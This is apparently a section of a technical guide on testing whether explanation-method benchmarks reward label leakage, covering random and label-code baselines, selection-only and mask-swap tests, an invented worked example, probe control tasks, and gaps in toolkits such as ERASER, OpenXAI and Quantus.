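A benchmark should record which label its score uses. Puli and colleagues distinguish between explaining data, where the labels come from the population, and explaining a model, where they come from the model's output. Their definition of encoding assumes that the explainer sees only the input, and they leave explainers that also see the observed label to future work.

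Finally, a benchmark should record whether the evaluator can adapt to the explainer, as it can if it trains on the explanations. How the benchmark fills the gaps left by removed features also matters, because a fixed blank is easy to exploit. Ellinson and colleagues point out that if the benchmark instead fills each gap with a random draw from that feature's own distribution, a predictor must first learn which combinations of values are unnatural.

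### Run three kinds of baseline

The score without explanations shows what the evaluator can do alone. Most studies with people use this baseline, according to *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018). The survey also describes a proposal to use "placebic" explanations, which contain no useful information, because people may respond well to anything that looks like an explanation.

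Random explanations should match the real ones in length and, for images, in shape. *Finding the right XAI method* (2023), a guide for climate scientists, draws random importance scores and redraws them whenever a test reruns the explainer, except when the test randomises the network to see whether the explanation changes. In that case the guide keeps the random explanation fixed, because an explanation that never changes is the worst case for that test. For a test based on predicting a label, the worst case is an explanation that only encodes the label.

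The benchmark should therefore include a deliberate code in every carrier that its format allows:

- Position: highlight the first 10% of the words for one class and the next 10% for the other.
- Token: include a full stop for one class and a comma for the other, and fill the rest of the highlight with random words.
- Length: highlight ten words for one class and eleven for the other, if the length can vary.
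- Wording: write a sentence that names the predicted class and gives no reason.

Pruthi and colleagues ran the position code alongside random highlights of the same length and a condition without explanations. Hsia and colleagues described the punctuation code but did not run it as a baseline. Poché and colleagues tested explanations that only name the class, and Jiang and colleagues tested bare answers. The recommendation to run a code in every carrier is an inference from these cases, not an established protocol.

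If any of these codes scores well above random, the benchmark rewards leakage.

A benchmark of written explanations can also withdraw credit when the answer appears in the text. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) does this when measuring how useful one model's reasoning is to another. It uses fixed rules to detect the correct answer in solutions to mathematics problems, and a language model to detect it in reasoning about multiple-choice questions. These detectors had F1 scores of 0.70 to 0.82 on hand-labelled sentences, so they missed some leaks or flagged some harmless sentences. A benchmark about the predicted label would need to search for that label instead of the correct answer.

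### Test the selection without its contents

The selection-only test keeps each mask but replaces all highlighted words or pixels with the same marker. A new classifier trains on the masks and predicts the label for new examples. If it does better than chance, the selection alone reveals something about the label.

Jacovi and Goldberg ran this test on text, and Rong and colleagues ran it on images by training ResNet-18, a standard image network, on masks alone. A written explanation has no mask, so the nearest equivalent is to check whether the evaluator can recover the answer from the explanation without the input, as LAS does.

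A positive result shows that the explanations contain information about the label, but the benchmark's own evaluator may not be able to use it. For example, a bag-of-words evaluator ignores word order, so it can't detect a label encoded in word positions.

### Swap selections between examples with the same prediction

Swapping masks between reviews measures how much of the benchmark's score could come from the label. The control pairs each review with another of similar length and the same predicted label, then swaps their masks. The evaluator receives each review's own words, but at the positions the explainer chose for the other review.

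Swapping masks between reviews with the same label preserves whatever the masks reveal about the label but breaks the connection between each mask and the content of its review. If the score stays well above random, the explainer may be conveying only the label, or it may be choosing positions that are informative in every review, such as the ending. The selection-only test can distinguish these cases, because a mask that is the same for every review reveals nothing about the label.

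The swap is an inference from Puli and colleagues' definition, not an established test. Mayne and colleagues ran a related test in which they kept the input but replaced a model's explanation with one from another model that gave the same answer.

If the evaluator receives only the highlight, a benchmark should swap only the masks. Swapping the highlighted words too would give the evaluator the same highlights with the same labels as before, so no explainer's score could change. Whole explanations can be swapped only when the evaluator also receives the input, as it usually does in tests of written explanations.

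### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A benchmark has 1,000 test reviews of 100 tokens each, and the classifier predicts "positive" for 500 and "negative" for the other 500. Each highlight contains ten tokens. The evaluator receives them in their original positions, with blanks everywhere else, and tries to recover the predicted label.

Four explainers enter:

- The genuine explainer highlights the words that most influenced the classifier.
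- The random explainer picks ten tokens at random.
- The position code marks tokens 1 to 10 for "positive" and 11 to 20 for "negative".
- The punctuation code marks nine random words, plus a full stop for "positive" or a comma for "negative".

Each test uses a new evaluator, trained on examples altered in the same way as the test examples. The evaluator in the last row is instead trained on randomly masked reviews, as in EVAL-X. The table shows how many of the 1,000 predicted labels each evaluator recovers.

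| Test | Genuine | Random | Position code | Punctuation code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Ordinary benchmark score | 900 | 650 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Selection only | 540 | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Masks swapped within each predicted label | 665 | 650 | 1,000 | 650 |
| Evaluator trained on random masks | 870 | 650 | 600 | 640 |

The ordinary score puts both codes above the genuine explainer, so this benchmark rewards leakage.

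The position code is easy to identify. Its masks alone reveal every label, and swapping them makes no difference. Its score collapses only when the evaluator could not have learned the code.

The genuine explainer leads random highlights by 250 labels on the ordinary score but by only 15 after the swap, so nearly all of its advantage depended on matching the highlight to the review. Its selection-only result of 540 is slightly above the range of about 469 to 531 that guessing would produce in 95% of runs. This could happen if, for example, reviewers tend to put complaints later than praise, but the link is too weak to explain a score of 900.

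The random explainer's score doesn't change after the swap either, so an unchanged score is a warning only if it is above the random baseline.

The punctuation code passes both diagnostic tests, and only the evaluator trained on random masks detects it. Its masks show no pattern because full stops and commas can appear anywhere in these reviews. Its score also falls to the random level after the swap, as a genuine explainer's would, because the swapped masks no longer land on the right punctuation.

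### False alarms

Both diagnostic tests can flag a good explanation. In Rong and colleagues' example, the label is whether an object is on the left or right of an image, so the object's location is real evidence. Yet the mask alone gives away the label, and a mask from another "left" image still covers the left side.

An evaluator trained on random masks can help resolve such cases. If it recognises the object in the visible pixels, it can also tell which side the object is on, so the explainer's choice of pixels adds no information. The evaluator's score should then stay high, whereas it would drop if the pixels' positions were an arbitrary code for the label.

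Swapping whole written explanations can cause a different false alarm. For the newsgroup classifier, hundreds of posts might have the same accurate explanation: "It contains the word 'Posting'." Swapping identical explanations can't change the score, even though they correctly describe what the classifier did. Researchers should therefore read a sample of the explanations before concluding that they convey only the label.

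### Misses

Some leaks pass nearly all of these tests. Hsia and colleagues' word-frequency explainer highlights words typical of the predicted label. These words can appear anywhere in a review, so the masks alone may reveal little about the label. Swapping the masks would replace the typical words with ordinary ones. A separately trained evaluator can also miss this leak.

The best way to handle this explainer is to include it as a baseline. A method that can't beat it hasn't shown that its highlights contain any information from the classifier beyond the predicted label. This is also an inference, and it applies to explanations of a model, not of the data.

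The diagnostic tests can also miss a hidden control-flow feature. In Puli and colleagues' three-coin example, coin c determines which of the other two coins the label copies. The explainer shows the copied coin but hides c, and the mask alone carries no information about the label. After a swap, the explainer's choice no longer depends on the current value of c, so the shown coin matches the label only 70% of the time instead of 90%. This looks like the result for a genuine explainer. STRIPE-X is designed to detect this kind of encoding.

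### Control tasks for probes

Researchers who study how language models work internally have dealt with a similar problem. They often train a probe, a small model that predicts a property such as a word's part of speech from the numbers a network computes for that word. High accuracy could mean that the network represents parts of speech, or only that the probe has learned which words are usually nouns.

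Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed also testing a probe on a control task that has no linguistic content. They gave every distinct word a random tag from the real task's set of 45, so "cat" had the same arbitrary tag wherever it appeared. A probe can do well on this control task only by memorising the tags. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

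| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real task, but the largest can memorise almost any set of tags. The choice of probe can also change what researchers conclude about the network. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer of the language model ELMo than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

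A label code has a similar role in an explanation benchmark, since it shows how well the evaluator can do without real evidence. But using a smaller model doesn't help here, because a linear evaluator that receives word positions can easily learn the position code. Subtracting the control score doesn't work either. In the invented example, the genuine explainer would score −100, which doesn't reflect its quality.

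Control tasks can also flag a probe wrongly. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a prompting-based probe reached 74.48% accuracy on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task. By this measure it was the least selective probe, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't help a probe learn random tags. A representation that identifies each word makes the tags easier to learn, so the control score depends on the representation as well as the probe.

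The method is still in use. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as a baseline for probes, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts it to control for position. The second paper's probes predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will produce a correct answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position.

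One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among states from the same position. This preserves the link between position and success but breaks any other link, much as the same-label swap preserves only the label information in the masks. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, so they had learned more than position.

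### What current toolkits include

ERASER has a random baseline but lists no label code. DeYoung and colleagues assign random scores to the words and average the results over ten runs, which gives a useful reference. On the medical-trials dataset, for example, comprehensiveness was −0.002 for attention and −0.001 for random scores, so attention did no better than random scores by that measure. The lack of a position code matters little for these scores because the original classifier can't learn one.

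ERASER has a more serious gap in how it treats models that select some words and predict from those alone. DeYoung and colleagues consider these models "inherently faithful" and report only their accuracy and their agreement with human highlights. But jointly trained models of this kind are the most likely to encode the label in their choice of words.

One ERASER result shows why the missing controls would be useful. On FEVER, where the task is to check claims against a text, Lei and colleagues' method predicted labels with an F1 score of 0.718, but its highlights did not overlap with the passages people had marked. A version trained on the human highlights did overlap with them (0.234) but classified no better (0.719). The first version's highlights may have encoded the label, or the claims alone may have been enough to guess it. A baseline without highlights and a selection-only test could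 help distinguish these possibilities.

*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) provides six explanation methods for tabular data and a baseline that assigns random importance to each feature. It lists no label code. One of its measures alters the features that an explanation ranks highest and records how much the prediction changes. On a credit dataset, SHAP scored 0.045, only slightly better than random importance at 0.039, while LIME scored 0.076. Like ERASER's scores, this measure uses a fixed model.

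The software toolkit Quantus offers more than 30 measures, including ROAD. Its *Getting Started* guide shows how to supply a custom explanation function, so a researcher could add a label code with a few lines of programming. Quantus also includes a measure from *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025), which compares an explanation with one that ranks the features in the opposite order. Like a random baseline, this gives a reference point for quality, but it isn't designed to test for leakage.

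Some benchmarks don't need a label-code control because they use models whose correct explanations are known. *XAI-Units* (2025) pairs datasets with models built from explicit formulas and compares each method's scores with the correct ones. Encoding the label doesn't improve a method's result because no evaluator has to guess it. However, a method that works on these simple, purpose-built models may fail on a large network.

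*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses models trained to respond to a planted trigger. It replaces the highlighted pixels with those from the same image without the trigger, instead of blanking them. This leaves no visible gap, and the paper argues that the mask then leaks negligible information about the class.

In a toolkit's documentation, "baseline" can mean a reference input rather than a comparison explanation. In XAI-Units, it is the input, usually all zeros, from which a method measures each feature's effect. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) also uses the word for a reference value, and examines how the choice of value affects explanations' scores. A toolkit can offer many baselines of this kind and still have no control for label leakage.
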